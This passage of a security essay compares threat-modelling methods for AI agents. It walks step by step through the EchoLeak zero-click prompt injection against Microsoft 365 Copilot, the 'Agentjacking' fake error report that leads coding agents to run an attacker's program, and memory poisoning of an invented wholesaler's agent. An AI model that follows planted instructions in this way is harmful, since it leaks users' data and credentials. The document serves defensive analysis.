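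Part of this criticism seems too strong. A poisoned data store is a case of tampering, and a reviewer can draw a message between two agents as a data flow like any other. STRIDE just doesn't remind the reviewer to look for these cases. Huang's point about autonomy is stronger. If an agent pursues the wrong goal with permissions it legitimately holds, a reviewer can record the damage under STRIDE but gets little help in anticipating the cause.

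### One poisoned note in both catalogues

Suppose the stranger writes to the wholesaler's inbox and says that an outside mailbox belongs to the company's auditor. The agent saves this as a note. A week later, someone writes from that mailbox to ask for the discount list. The agent finds the note, searches the shared drive and sends the list.

OWASP classifies the false note as memory poisoning (T1), the category a reviewer reaches by answering yes to the question about stored memory. The scenarios listed under T1 are similar to this one. In one, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until its memory records charter flights as free.

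The matching playbook recommends tracking where each memory came from, accepting lasting memories only from trusted sources, deleting them after a set time, and keeping snapshots so that the company can restore an earlier state. Recording the source is not enough by itself, because the model can ignore a label. Software that blocks the agent from saving anything from a stranger's email would prevent the attack, but it would also stop the agent from remembering that a new customer prefers deliveries on Tuesdays. A compromise is to check certain kinds of claims before saving them, in this case by looking up the auditor's address in the company's records. The playbook's more ambitious suggestions, such as having several agents validate each lasting memory, are hard to justify for a business with one agent.

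The false note is only part of the attack. The search and the outgoing mail belong under T2, tool misuse, and one of OWASP's scenarios for T2 involves poisoned memory. The stranger's pose as an auditor arguably belongs under T9, identity spoofing. In the Top 10, the note falls under ASI06, which Sotiropoulos illustrates with an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and affected its answers weeks later.

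MAESTRO has no entry called memory poisoning. In Layer 2, data operations, data tampering is a closer match than data poisoning. Data tampering covers changes to stored data, whereas Huang defines data poisoning as manipulating training data, and the wholesaler doesn't train anything. The fit is still awkward because the agent wrote the note itself, using a function that worked as its developers intended, and the stranger never touched the memory file. "Compromised RAG pipelines" may fit better if the agent retrieves its notes by searching them. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. The consequences appear in Layer 7, as tool misuse.

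Poisoned memory has its own name and question in OWASP's list, so a reviewer who has never heard of it is much more likely to discover it there than in the other catalogue. A reviewer who already knows about it can classify it in either.

### Singapore's two documents

Researchers at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design wanted something simpler for developers. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, consider threat modelling in the style of MAESTRO and OWASP highly complex for people without security training. Their Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework looks for risks in three places:

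- **components**, meaning the model, instructions, tools and memory;
- **design**, meaning how agents connect, what each may access, and how people monitor them;
- **capabilities**, meaning what the system can do on its own, such as run code, make payments or send official communications.

Each entry in the framework's risk register combines one of these sources with a way of failing and a resulting harm. There are three ways of failing: the agent performs badly, someone manipulates it from outside, or a tool or resource malfunctions. Poisoned memory is RISK-010, under components. The entry covers memory that someone corrupts "intentionally or inadvertently", so it also applies if an honest customer gives the agent a wrong address.

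Khoo and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on an invented agent called Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports. They identify 38 risks from its components, design and capabilities. The team scores each risk from one to five for impact and likelihood, then keeps those that reach a threshold, here three for impact and four for likelihood. Ten risks remain, and the register links them to 17 controls. Some controls are mandatory, some are standard measures that a team may adapt, and others are recommended for high-risk systems. For an invented coding agent, 25 of 48 risks remain, partly because its owner sets a lower threshold.

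The scores depend slightly on assumptions about the attacker. Prompt injection through websites, for example, gets the maximum likelihood for Researcher, partly because the attacker needs no access to the system. But a team can complete the procedure without writing down which attacker it has in mind.

The threshold can also exclude threats that matter mainly in combination. A false note in the wholesaler's memory file does little harm by itself, so a reviewer might give it a low impact score and drop it. The note would then be missing when someone analysed how the discount list could leave the company. Khoo and colleagues recognise that interactions between capabilities create their own risks, but count them among the "residual" risks that a team should look for after applying the controls. That is late for an agent whose main danger, as with Willison's "trifecta", comes from a combination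 of capabilities.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published *Securing Agentic AI*, an addendum to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems, on 17 June 2026, after the consultation in which CrowdStrike took part. Under this guidance, system owners first map an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps in its task, and look for points where attackers could exploit a vulnerability. They then choose controls for each stage of development. The examples include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection.

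For the wholesaler, such a map would run from the incoming mail to the memory file, then to the search and the reply, which makes the poisoned note easier to follow than in MAESTRO's layers. The consultation draft also included taint tracing, or marking data from an untrusted source and following where it goes. AmChamSG, the American chamber of commerce in Singapore, expected the draft to help organisations choose suitable controls and singled out taint tracing and the workflow maps as useful additions. It also asked for guidance on taint tracing, which lends some support to the earlier view of Khoo and colleagues that one such method was among those too complex for untrained developers.

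### What the catalogues do well

The wholesaler's attack tree had the theft of the discount list at its root, so it didn't include an agent that stops answering customers or one that leaves no record of what it did. OWASP's list covers these as T4 and T8. ARC's register includes an agent that makes promises its company can't keep. This can happen without an attacker, and the wholesaler might well care more about an invented 40% discount than about the secrecy of the list. Somebody who starts with a single goal can miss all of these threats, but can find them by reading through the catalogues.

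Shared threat names help people in different organisations establish that they are discussing the same problem, as when a vendor and a customer both use OWASP's label T1. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that publications by Microsoft and NVIDIA refer to OWASP's agent guidance, and that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft use its threat list in products.

The category names leave room to classify the same incident differently, even within OWASP. In 2025 an attacker put a destructive prompt into the code repository of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly published it. OWASP treats this as a supply chain attack in its longer list, whereas Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it to illustrate tool misuse. Both classifications are reasonable, since the attack came in through the supply chain and was meant to make the agent misuse its tools, but each captures only one of these aspects.

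The links from threats to controls are probably the greatest help to a non-specialist. A developer who declares that an agent can search the web learns from ARC's register that malicious websites are a risk, and that filtering the content before it enters the prompt is one control. The developer doesn't need an attack tree or much knowledge of attackers. It is still unclear whether this produces safer systems. Khoo and colleagues had not yet tested ARC empirically, and they say OWASP's threat list has not been formally evaluated either.

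### Why the order of steps matters

A more elaborate classification from September 2026 shows how much a catalogue can record about a threat without recording a path. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and sorted the threats into 32 families. They argue that sorting by a single dimension, such as the affected component, can obscure how an attack travels through a system. They therefore describe each family with four sets of labels:

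T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the set of affected surfaces, such as memory or tools. B is the set of boundaries where the threat enters or spreads, such as the one between an agent and its environment. P is the set of violated security properties, and A is the set of system architectures in which researchers have tested the threat.

For memory poisoning, S is memory and knowledge, B includes the boundaries with the environment and with tools, and P is the integrity of the agent's state and knowledge. Researchers have tested memory poisoning in single agents and in some multi-agent systems.

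The extra dimensions separate threats that a catalogue organised by boundary alone would group together. Baek and colleagues compare two attack studies, AiTM and MAMA, that both concern communication between agents. The selected AiTM test redirected the agents' behaviour, while MAMA measured how much personal information leaked. The safest arrangement of agents also differed between the studies. Agents connected in a chain were particularly vulnerable in AiTM but generally leaked relatively little in MAMA.

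But the four sets do not record the order of events or what caused what, as Baek and colleagues state. Two attacks on the wholesaler show why this matters. In the auditor attack, the stranger plants a false note, and the agent later relies on it to send the discount list. In another attack, the stranger's first mail persuades the agent to send the list immediately. The agent then saves a note that the stranger is an approved recipient, which makes the next request easier.

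Both attacks affect reasoning, memory and tools. Both enter through the same mail, corrupt the agent's knowledge, exceed its authority and breach confidentiality, so their labels are identical. If the wholesaler checks every note before the agent uses it, that stops the auditor attack but not the first leak in the other attack. Checking outgoing addresses against the customer register stops both. The reviewer can see this from the sequence of steps but not from the labels.

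A reviewer also cannot reconstruct the attack sequence from the rows of the classification. Baek and colleagues caution that the labels in a row summarise a family of threats and may not all apply to a single attack.

They also reviewed 22 attack studies that released code, data or other materials, to see what researchers have demonstrated. Sixteen tested single agents. The studies focused most on prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools, and less on attacks that persist across sessions. These findings describe only the selected studies. Still, the wholesaler shouldn't assume that the week between the false note and the theft is as well studied as memory poisoning in general.

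OWASP's worked examples partly restore the sequence of attack steps. The three examples cover an office assistant with access to mail and files, a set of home security cameras, and a system that processes expense claims. Individual entries often contain a short chain. For the office assistant, the tool misuse entry describes a complete path from initial access to theft, in which hidden text makes the assistant search for sensitive information and then send it to the attacker in a calendar invitation.

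Each attack path stays within a single entry, though. The model of the office assistant goes through 11 threats one at a time, and eight of them include an example that begins with indirect prompt injection. In an attack tree, those eight could share a branch, and the reviewer would see that making injection harder weakens all of them. Similarly, the expense example separately describes an attacker who teaches the agent to accept fraudulent claims, one who floods reviewers with approval requests, and one who removes transactions from the logs. A single fraudster might well do all three, but the example doesn't include a combined attack.

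MAESTRO's cross-layer step is a more direct answer because it requires the reviewer to ask how one weakness leads to another. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the container that runs an agent (Layer 4), then plants malicious data in the agent's data store (Layer 2), which corrupts the model at its next update (Layer 1).

For the wholesaler, that chain would end at the data store, since the company rents its model and never updates it. The poisoned note would still cause harm because the agent reads the memory file directly. A reviewer who understands the system can adapt the example fairly easily, but finding a new chain is harder. Seven layers give 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs to consider, before counting the individual threats in each layer or any chain with three steps. MAESTRO provides the question and five broad types of answer, but no notation for recording that an attacker needs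 two things together or can choose between them, and no rule for deciding which of the 42 pairs deserve attention. An attacker's goal would provide such a rule. For example, a reviewer worried about the discount list could begin with the outgoing mail and consider only the layers from which someone could influence it.

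## EchoLeak: a data theft that crossed several approved components

The wholesaler's discount list is invented, but researchers have demonstrated the same kind of theft against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending an employee one email. Aim Labs named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

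Only employees can ask Copilot questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public accounts, adds that Copilot could not send email by itself. An attacker therefore needed another way to get instructions to Copilot and a way to get data out.

### From one email to a leak

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the researchers' own account. In outline, the attack went like this:

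1. The attacker sends an employee a mail containing instructions that seem meant for the employee. The mail never mentions AI, and Microsoft's classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injection, lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the mail, which covers many office topics so that it will match many questions.
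3. The model processes the mail together with internal documents and follows its instructions. It writes the most sensitive information it has into a web address that leads to the attacker's server.
4. Copilot's software removes outside links from answers, but it doesn't recognise a less common way of writing them, so the address survives.
5. The address is marked as an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it without waiting for a click.
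6. The browser loads images only from approved domains. One of them belongs to Microsoft Teams and hosts a service that fetches outside addresses on request. Through this service, the address and the data in it reach the attacker.

In the mail, the attacker also tells the reader not to refer to it, so Copilot doesn't name it as a source. The attack is "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the mail or click on anything. It only works if somebody asks Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the mail.

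Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, interviewed Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security. Gruss's team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs and Microsoft disclosed the vulnerability publicly on 11 June 2025. Gruss thought five months was very long for a fix, and said one reason was the time it took to involve the right teams at Microsoft.

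Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, gave it 7.5 (high). Both scores appear in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the vulnerability record. The raters agreed that the attack works over a network, needs no account or user action, and seriously damages confidentiality. They disagreed about whether it also causes a small loss of integrity and about "scope", which is whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component, as Microsoft judged it does.

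Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected, and on 14 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the vulnerability's record. The theft is therefore a demonstration by researchers, although the product they attacked was in everyday use.

### What STRIDE finds at each element

The following table applies STRIDE to the main elements on the attack's route. It is a reconstruction for illustration, not Microsoft's own review.

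| Element | What a reviewer would record | Control in place |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sender | Spoofing: the sender poses as someone else | Ordinary mail security |
| Mailbox and company files | Information disclosure: someone reads material without permission | Copilot can read only what the employee may read |
| The model and the software around it | Elevation of privilege: outside text acts as an instruction | Injection classifier |
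| Answer on its way to the browser | Information disclosure: a link carries data to an outside address | Link filter |
| Browser | Information disclosure: the page contacts an outside server | List of approved domains |
| Teams service | Elevation of privilege: it makes requests on behalf of people it shouldn't serve | Unclear, and the service may not be on Copilot's diagram |

STRIDE does quite well here. Spoofing is irrelevant, since the attack works from any sender's address, but the table includes the injection and the ways data can leave. Published reviews support this. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applied STRIDE to five components of systems that use a common protocol for connecting models to tools. Most of the threats fell under tampering and information disclosure, and the most common attacks were prompt injection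 and instructions hidden in a tool's description. The reviewers took the threats to the model itself from OWASP's list for language models, so someone using only STRIDE's six categories might have found fewer.

Nearly every row in the table has a control beside it, so a reviewer could reasonably mark those rows as dealt with. But the table has no place to record that they are steps in a single attack.

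This becomes harder to notice as a system grows. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a business system that reads customers' emails and uses language models to write market reports. Their diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. Applying the usual number of STRIDE categories to each kind of element would give a reviewer 10 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 27 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 166 questions, each about a single element.

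### The theft as an attack tree

An attack tree for the same case starts from the theft. A star marks each leaf whose removal would stop every attack in the tree.

**Goal: confidential data from an employee's Copilot session reaches an outsider (AND)**

- Planted text gets in front of the model (AND)
  - Outside text reaches the employee's mailbox or files ★
  - The text passes the injection classifier ★
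  - Copilot retrieves the text to answer a question ★
- Confidential material is in the same prompt ★
- The model follows the text and writes the material into a web address ★
- The address carries the material out (AND)
  - The address survives the link filter ★
  - Something requests the address (OR)
    - The employee clicks on a link
    - The browser loads an image through an approved service (OR)
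      - SharePoint, if the employee accepts an invitation from the attacker
      - Teams, with no action by the employee

The SharePoint branch comes from Ravia, whose team found that route first and then looked for one that needed no help from the victim.

The Teams service has no star. Repairing only that service would have helped, because EchoLeak would no longer have been zero-click, but the attacker could still have stolen data by waiting for a click or sending an invitation. Repairing the link filter stops all three variants, provided the repair covers images as well as links.

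Some starred leaves are harder to remove than others. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The classifier is probabilistic, and so is any attempt to make the model ignore outside instructions. A company also can't stop accepting outside mail. The three remaining leaves, where a deterministic rule could work, are retrieval, the mixing of outside mail with confidential files, and the link filter. Rules for the first two would make Copilot less useful, because employees often want answers that draw on both a customer's email and an internal document.

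The tree also helps explain an apparent contradiction in the case study. In Reddy and Gujral's theoretical matrix of defences and attack steps, using only internal sources by default fails against the final, zero-click step. Yet they write elsewhere that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. These claims can both be right, because the rule doesn't affect the browser but does block an earlier leaf under an AND node, which leaves the later steps with no data to carry. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack or test the defences, so the matrix is best read as a set of expectations.

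Their adversary model covers the attacker's goal and access, but not skill or resources. The attacker is someone outside the organisation who wants internal information and can send mail or documents, but can't query Copilot. Aim's researchers spent three months on Copilot, which suggests that finding the chain took considerable skill. Repeating it would have taken much less, and CISA classed the attack as one that can be automated. A defender who assumed the $1,000 stranger from the wholesaler's adversary model could have ruled out that stranger discovering EchoLeak, but not using it if somebody had published the method before the fix.

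### Isolated events and connected campaigns

EchoLeak is the leading example in an argument against reviewing agents one component at a time. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, makes the argument from experience as a security architect. (Christian Schneider is not the Schneier who popularised attack trees.) In Schneider's illustration, a reviewer applies STRIDE to four parts of an assistant and passes them all:

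- the mail intake, because access to the mailbox requires authentication;
- the retrieval system, because it filters what it fetches;
- the model, because only authorised people can reach it or its instructions;
- the tool connections, because each has a permission check.

An attack like EchoLeak can then go through all four without breaking any of them. Schneider concludes that component review treats attacks as isolated events "while attackers treat them as stateful campaigns".

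Schneider names three things that STRIDE does not naturally represent. The first is meaning that persists, as when an agent's later reasoning depends on text an attacker supplied earlier. The second is causation across components, as when a planted email affects what the model retrieves, then what it plans, then which tool it uses. The third is the harmful combination of legitimate functions that each work as intended.

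The second of these fits EchoLeak best, though "campaign" is a strong word for it, because once the mail arrived, the whole attack could take place within one answer. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides attacks that begin with prompt injection into seven stages, which attackers may skip or merge: initial access, gaining privileges, reconnaissance, persistence, remote control, spreading to other systems, and the final objective. EchoLeak didn't need to plant anything in long-term memory or spread to other users. The auditor attack on the wholesaler, with a week between the false note and the theft, is closer to what Schneider describes.

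### Schneider's five zones

As a remedy, Schneider proposes a procedure for finding attack paths, with threat names taken from existing catalogues. The reviewer first divides the system into five zones.

| Zone | What it covers | In the EchoLeak case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Input surfaces | Every channel that brings data into the agent's context | The employee's question, outside mail and internal files |
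| 2 Planning and reasoning | Where the agent interprets its goal and decides what to do | The model follows the mail |
| 3 Tool execution | Searches, calls to other services, file operations and code | The search that retrieves the mail |
| 4 Memory and state | The conversation, intermediate results and stored notes | The chat history, which could also leak |
| 5 Inter-agent communication | Messages between agents | Not involved |

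In the first three of the procedure's eight steps, the reviewer maps the system to the zones, lists where in each zone an attacker could introduce content, and follows a concrete attack from each entry point through the other zones. At every stage the reviewer asks what could go wrong, which control would prevent it, and what would happen if that control failed.

The next three steps turn the most dangerous paths into attack trees. The reviewer labels each node with a name from OWASP's Top 10 for agents and uses the label to look up possible controls. Going by Schneider's labels for similar nodes, the EchoLeak tree might look like this:

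| Part of the tree | Zone | OWASP name |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves the planted text | 3 | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning |
| The model follows it | 2 | ASI01 Agent goal hijack |
| The data leaves through an approved service | 3 | ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation |

The tree keeps the order of the steps and the AND and OR branches, and the labels link each node to a playbook that other people recognise. This avoids the weakness of the catalogues, which confine an attack path to a single entry.

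Since May 2026, a table published by OWASP has linked the labels to AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Schneider warns that the table shows which requirements are relevant to a risk, not whether they are sufficient. For example, AIUC-1 requires evidence of which services an agent may reach. Copilot's page had a list of allowed services, but the EchoLeak attack went through one of them.

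In the last two steps, the reviewer challenges the controls and checks the whole system for omissions, using MAESTRO's layers and Willison's "lethal trifecta". The check for omissions is needed because the five zones cover how data enters and spreads, but none is devoted to output. *Every Component Passed Review*, a conference talk by Schneider, places image loading under tool execution. A reviewer who takes "tools" to mean the functions the model can call might not think of the browser, since Copilot never called it.

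### Would a better data flow diagram have exposed the flaw?

Suppose a reviewer had drawn Copilot's data flows and marked in red the outside mail entering the prompt and the browser's requests to other servers. The drawing would also show the confidential files connected to the same model. Anyone who saw it would probably ask whether the mail could make the model send the files out through the browser, which is roughly how EchoLeak worked.

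So an architecture-centred method can expose the threat, as long as the diagram includes the browser. The four parts in Schneider's illustration don't include the browser, even though the data left through it. That hypothetical review fails at least partly because the reviewer left out an element, which is a different fault from examining elements one by one.

The diagram would be more useful with a rule from NCC Group. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* recommends that designers deny a language model anything they would deny an attacker. In another article, NCC Group argues that there is no secure way to expose a model to untrusted data and also trust its output. By that reasoning, once Copilot has read a stranger's mail, its answer is untrusted too. The reviewer can then ask the questions web developers have long asked about a browser displaying a page that a stranger may have written.

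*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, builds some of this reasoning into STRIDE. For each threat, it records the boundary, the attacker-controlled data that crosses it, the privileged operation that follows, and the component in between. It also splits tampering into two categories, one for data that enters the prompt and one for data that reaches the tools. Each row of its table therefore links a cause to an effect, unlike an ordinary list of threats per element.

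But exposing a threat doesn't necessarily reveal the flaw that lets an attack through. Microsoft evidently knew about the threat, since it had put controls at the input, at the output and in the browser. Gruss said that Microsoft "tried to block it in multiple paths across the chain". The attack succeeded because the classifier missed its wording, the link filter didn't recognise a notation it used, and one service would fetch any address. Data flow diagrams don't show which notations a filter recognises, and an attack tree wouldn't either until somebody tried to get past the filter. The list of approved domains had more than two dozen entries, and Ravia describes the search through the services behind them as tedious.

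These details also weaken the claim that every component worked properly. A slide in Schneider's talk is headed "What went wrong wasn't a bug", but the vulnerability record classifies EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise special elements in output before another component uses it. A careful review of the link filter alone could have found that flaw. The Teams service is better evidence for Schneider's view. Fetching an outside address was presumably its job, and a reviewer of Teams would have had little reason to think about Copilot. The service became dangerous only when combined with a model that strangers could influence and a link filter that could be bypassed.

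Hernan and colleagues had already warned about such combinations. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) cites a case from outside AI in which STRIDE was applied to a test system for power-grid measurements. The method proved lightweight and effective for individual components, but the case came with the same warning about combinations.

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) used the two approaches in sequence, building attack trees from threats found in a STRIDE analysis of a healthcare system. It treated data flows across trust boundaries as possible attack paths and assumed that flows within a boundary were secure. Under that assumption, a reviewer who placed Copilot's page and the Teams service inside one boundary because both belong to Microsoft would have missed the last step of the EchoLeak attack.

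Schneider also keeps STRIDE. The method "augments" traditional threat modelling, and Schneider ends the talk by saying that STRIDE still works for the component-oriented aspects of a system. That more modest position fits EchoLeak better than the slogan about isolated events. STRIDE could have found the weakness in the link filter, and following the attack across components would have shown how much depended on that filter. Schneider supports the method with professional experience and worked examples, and also sells assessments that use it. Neither is a reason to dismiss it, but the evidence doesn't show how often the method finds attacks that a good STRIDE review would miss.

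### The lethal trifecta as a quicker check

Willison's "lethal trifecta" leads to the same warning with less work. If an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, an attacker can probably steal the data, and the remedy is to remove one of the three. Copilot had all three, because it read the employee's files, retrieved strangers' mail, and wrote answers that could make a browser contact another server.

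The check needs no adversary model because the attacker only has to be able to put text where the agent will read it. Willison also assumes that the model will sometimes follow that text. Three of the four branches directly under the root of the EchoLeak tree correspond to the trifecta. The fourth, that the model follows the attacker's text, is the one Willison assumes.

On the day of the disclosure, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The June essay on the trifecta lists many of them, including one on Microsoft Copilot from August 2024. Willison also saw no need for Aim Labs' new term, "LLM scope violation", which means that untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia defends the term by comparing it to the precise name for an older kind of memory error, which helped engineers design a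 specific protection against that error. Willison seems right that the underlying weakness is old. The narrower term could still help someone building a detector, because it describes what to look for, an outside email that refers to information beyond itself.

The trifecta is hard to misunderstand, and a designer can quickly apply it to the wholesaler's agent before anyone has estimated what a competitor would pay. But it doesn't cover damage other than data theft, such as a false delivery date in the memory file. It also flags many useful assistants, since reading private files and outside mail is much of what people want them to do. A company that can't give up any of the trifecta's three elements needs the tree, or something like it, to decide which leaves to block.

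It is also harder than it looks to tell whether an agent can send data out. Willison observes that vendors usually respond to these attacks by closing the outbound channel. Microsoft's designers could have believed in good faith that Copilot had no such channel, because they had a link filter and a list of approved domains. In 2026, Ayush Paul found a similar hole in the web-fetching tool of Anthropic's assistant Claude, whose design was meant to prevent data theft and had impressed Willison. A cautious reviewer would therefore count an outbound channel as open until someone has tried hard to get data through it and failed.

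## Established attacker-centred methods applied to a hijacked coding agent

In the EchoLeak attack, the hard part was getting data out of Copilot. A coding agent makes this easier because it can run programs on a developer's machine, including one that sends data out. In June 2026 the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack of this kind, which it called "Agentjacking". The attack is a good test for four methods that predate AI agents: PASTA, persona non grata, the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE's ATT&CK.

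### A fake error report

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. When a page crashes in a customer's browser, the page sends Sentry a report for the developers to read later. It does this using a key called a DSN, which is in the site's public code. The DSN can be used to send reports but not to read them, and Sentry tells developers that the key is safe to publish. Anyone who visits the site can therefore use it to send their own reports.

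Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), published on 9 June, describes an attack that goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker sends Sentry a false error report that includes a "Resolution" section, which looks just like Sentry's own advice.
2. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors. The agent fetches them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools.
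3. The agent follows the false advice and runs a command that downloads and starts the attacker's program.
4. The program has the same rights as the developer, so it can collect cloud keys and passwords for code repositories and send them to the attacker.

Tenet tested the attack with its own harmless program. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The attack worked even when the prompt told the agent to ignore untrusted data.

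Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys, but such an organisation is in danger only if it also has an agent that reads the reports and can run commands. Hackread's *Agentjacking* gives more direct evidence, reporting that agents at more than 100 organisations ran the test program. The ratio of the two figures, about 4%, isn't a success rate, because many of the 2,388 may have had no such agent.

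Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one piece of text from Tenet's demonstration. An attacker who words the report differently can presumably get past the filter.

To illustrate the four methods, suppose the furniture wholesaler also runs a web shop. A single developer maintains it with a coding agent connected to Sentry. The agent runs on the developer's laptop, which also stores the keys to the company's cloud account, where the customer database is kept.

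### PASTA: from business objectives to a price for the risk

Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana developed PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, and described it in their 2015 book, *Risk Centric Threat Modeling*. The reviewer works through seven stages, starting with what the business needs rather than with the attacker or the software. The right-hand column shows what a review of the web shop might produce.

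| Stage | Result for the web shop |
|---|---|
| 1 Define objectives | Keep the shop open, protect customer data, and let the developer fix errors quickly |
| 2 Define the technical scope | The laptop, the coding agent, Sentry, the cloud account and the public registry from which the agent downloads packages |
| 3 Break down the application | A diagram on which error reports travel from any visitor's browser through Sentry to the agent, and from there to the command line |
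| 4 Analyse threats | Thieves who sell cloud keys, and a competitor who wants customer data |
| 5 Analyse vulnerabilities and weaknesses | Strangers can write error reports, the agent can run downloaded code, and valuable keys are within its reach |
| 6 Model attacks | An attack tree that joins these weaknesses, and a trial with a harmless report |
| 7 Analyse risk and impact | An estimate of the loss, and a choice of measures |

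The attacker first appears at stage 4, but the earlier stages affect which attackers the reviewer considers. For example, a reviewer who has written down "protect customer data" will look for attackers who want that data.

PASTA adds most to the attack tree in Stage 7. A simple estimate of the yearly loss is the chance that somebody tries the attack in a given year, times the chance that it works, times the cost if it does. Suppose the wholesaler guesses a 10% chance of an attempt and a cost of $200,000, and takes the 85% success rate from Tenet's tests. The expected loss is then 0.10 × 0.85 × $200,000 = $17,000 a year.

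The wholesaler could move the cloud keys off the laptop, so that a successful attack costs only $20,000 and the expected loss falls to $1,700. Or it could make the agent ask the developer before every command. If the developer rejects half of the malicious ones, the expected loss falls to $8,500. On these figures, moving the keys is better whatever the chance of an attempt, because both losses are proportional to that chance. But whether either measure is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of an attempt. If it is 1% rather than 10%, the expected loss without either measure is $1,700 a year, and the time a developer spends approving hundreds of commands may cost more than that.

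In introducing MAESTRO, Huang credits PASTA with ranking threats by their effect on the business and making the reviewer think about attackers' motives. Huang also argues that PASTA takes a lot of work, may not suit fast-moving development, and gives no detailed guidance on weaknesses specific to AI, such as adversarial attacks, model extraction (copying a model by querying it), poisoned data and manipulated goals. Huang suggests adding new risk categories for these.

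Agentjacking supports only part of this. The attacker doesn't extract a model or poison training data. "Manipulated goal" doesn't fit well either, because the agent is still trying to fix the errors, as the developer asked. The attacker has supplied a false way of doing it. A reviewer with an extra category for manipulated goals could see that the agent's goal had not changed and miss the attack.

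The useful question for the web shop is which tools return text that strangers can write. This is a question about trust boundaries, and stage 3 of PASTA leads to it naturally. But PASTA doesn't include the fact that the agent may act on such text as if it were an instruction, and a reviewer who doesn't know this could draw the correct diagram and see nothing wrong with it. Huang is therefore right that PASTA needs AI-specific knowledge, though in this case a list like OWASP's at stage 5 would supply it without any change to the seven stages.

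The complaint that the method takes too much effort seems stronger. A developer can connect an agent to another service in a few minutes, and each connection may bring in text from new strangers. Developers are unlikely to repeat all seven stages every time. A workable compromise would be to do the full analysis once and repeat only stages 3, 5 and 6 for each new connection, unless the connection gives the agent access to something the business did not consider in stage 1.

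### Persona non grata: inventing the people who would misuse the system

Designers often invent typical users, called personas, to remind themselves whom they are designing for. In 2014 the software engineering researcher Jane Cleland-Huang proposed inventing personas for unwanted users too. A team creates a few of these personas and gives each one motives, skills and some form of access. It then writes down how each would misuse the system and turns those misuses into security requirements. Chu's four scales, from the earlier discussion of adversary models, could serve as a checklist for writing the personas.

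Three personas for the web shop might be:

- **Kit, who sells stolen cloud keys.** Kit has a published attack method and a list of thousands of websites. Furniture is of no interest, and Kit moves on if the first report to a site doesn't work.
- **Robin, who works for a competitor.** Robin wants the customer database, has $1,000 to spend, and is willing to try for a month.
- **Ash, a former contractor with a grudge.** Ash knows the shop's code and knows that the developer has the agent clear the errors every Monday. Ash wants to cause losses and has no use for stolen data.

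Kit's attack is essentially the one Tenet demonstrated. Moving the keys off the laptop or letting the agent install only approved packages makes it much less profitable. Robin would carry out the same attack more patiently, and might try several more wordings after Kit had given up.

Ash could instead send a report that describes a believable error in the checkout and recommends a believable fix that also removes a check on discount codes. The agent would only edit the shop's code, which is its job, without downloading anything or sending anything out, so the measures that stop Kit wouldn't help. The wholesaler would need someone other than the agent to review changes to the checkout, ideally with a note of which error report led to each change.

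Tenet's demonstration involved a downloaded program, so it isn't evidence that Ash's attack would work. The agent might notice that the check is there for a reason. The wholesaler can easily test this by sending such a report to a copy of its own system. A persona is useful if it leads to a test like this, even when the test shows the worry was unfounded.

#### The agent as a persona

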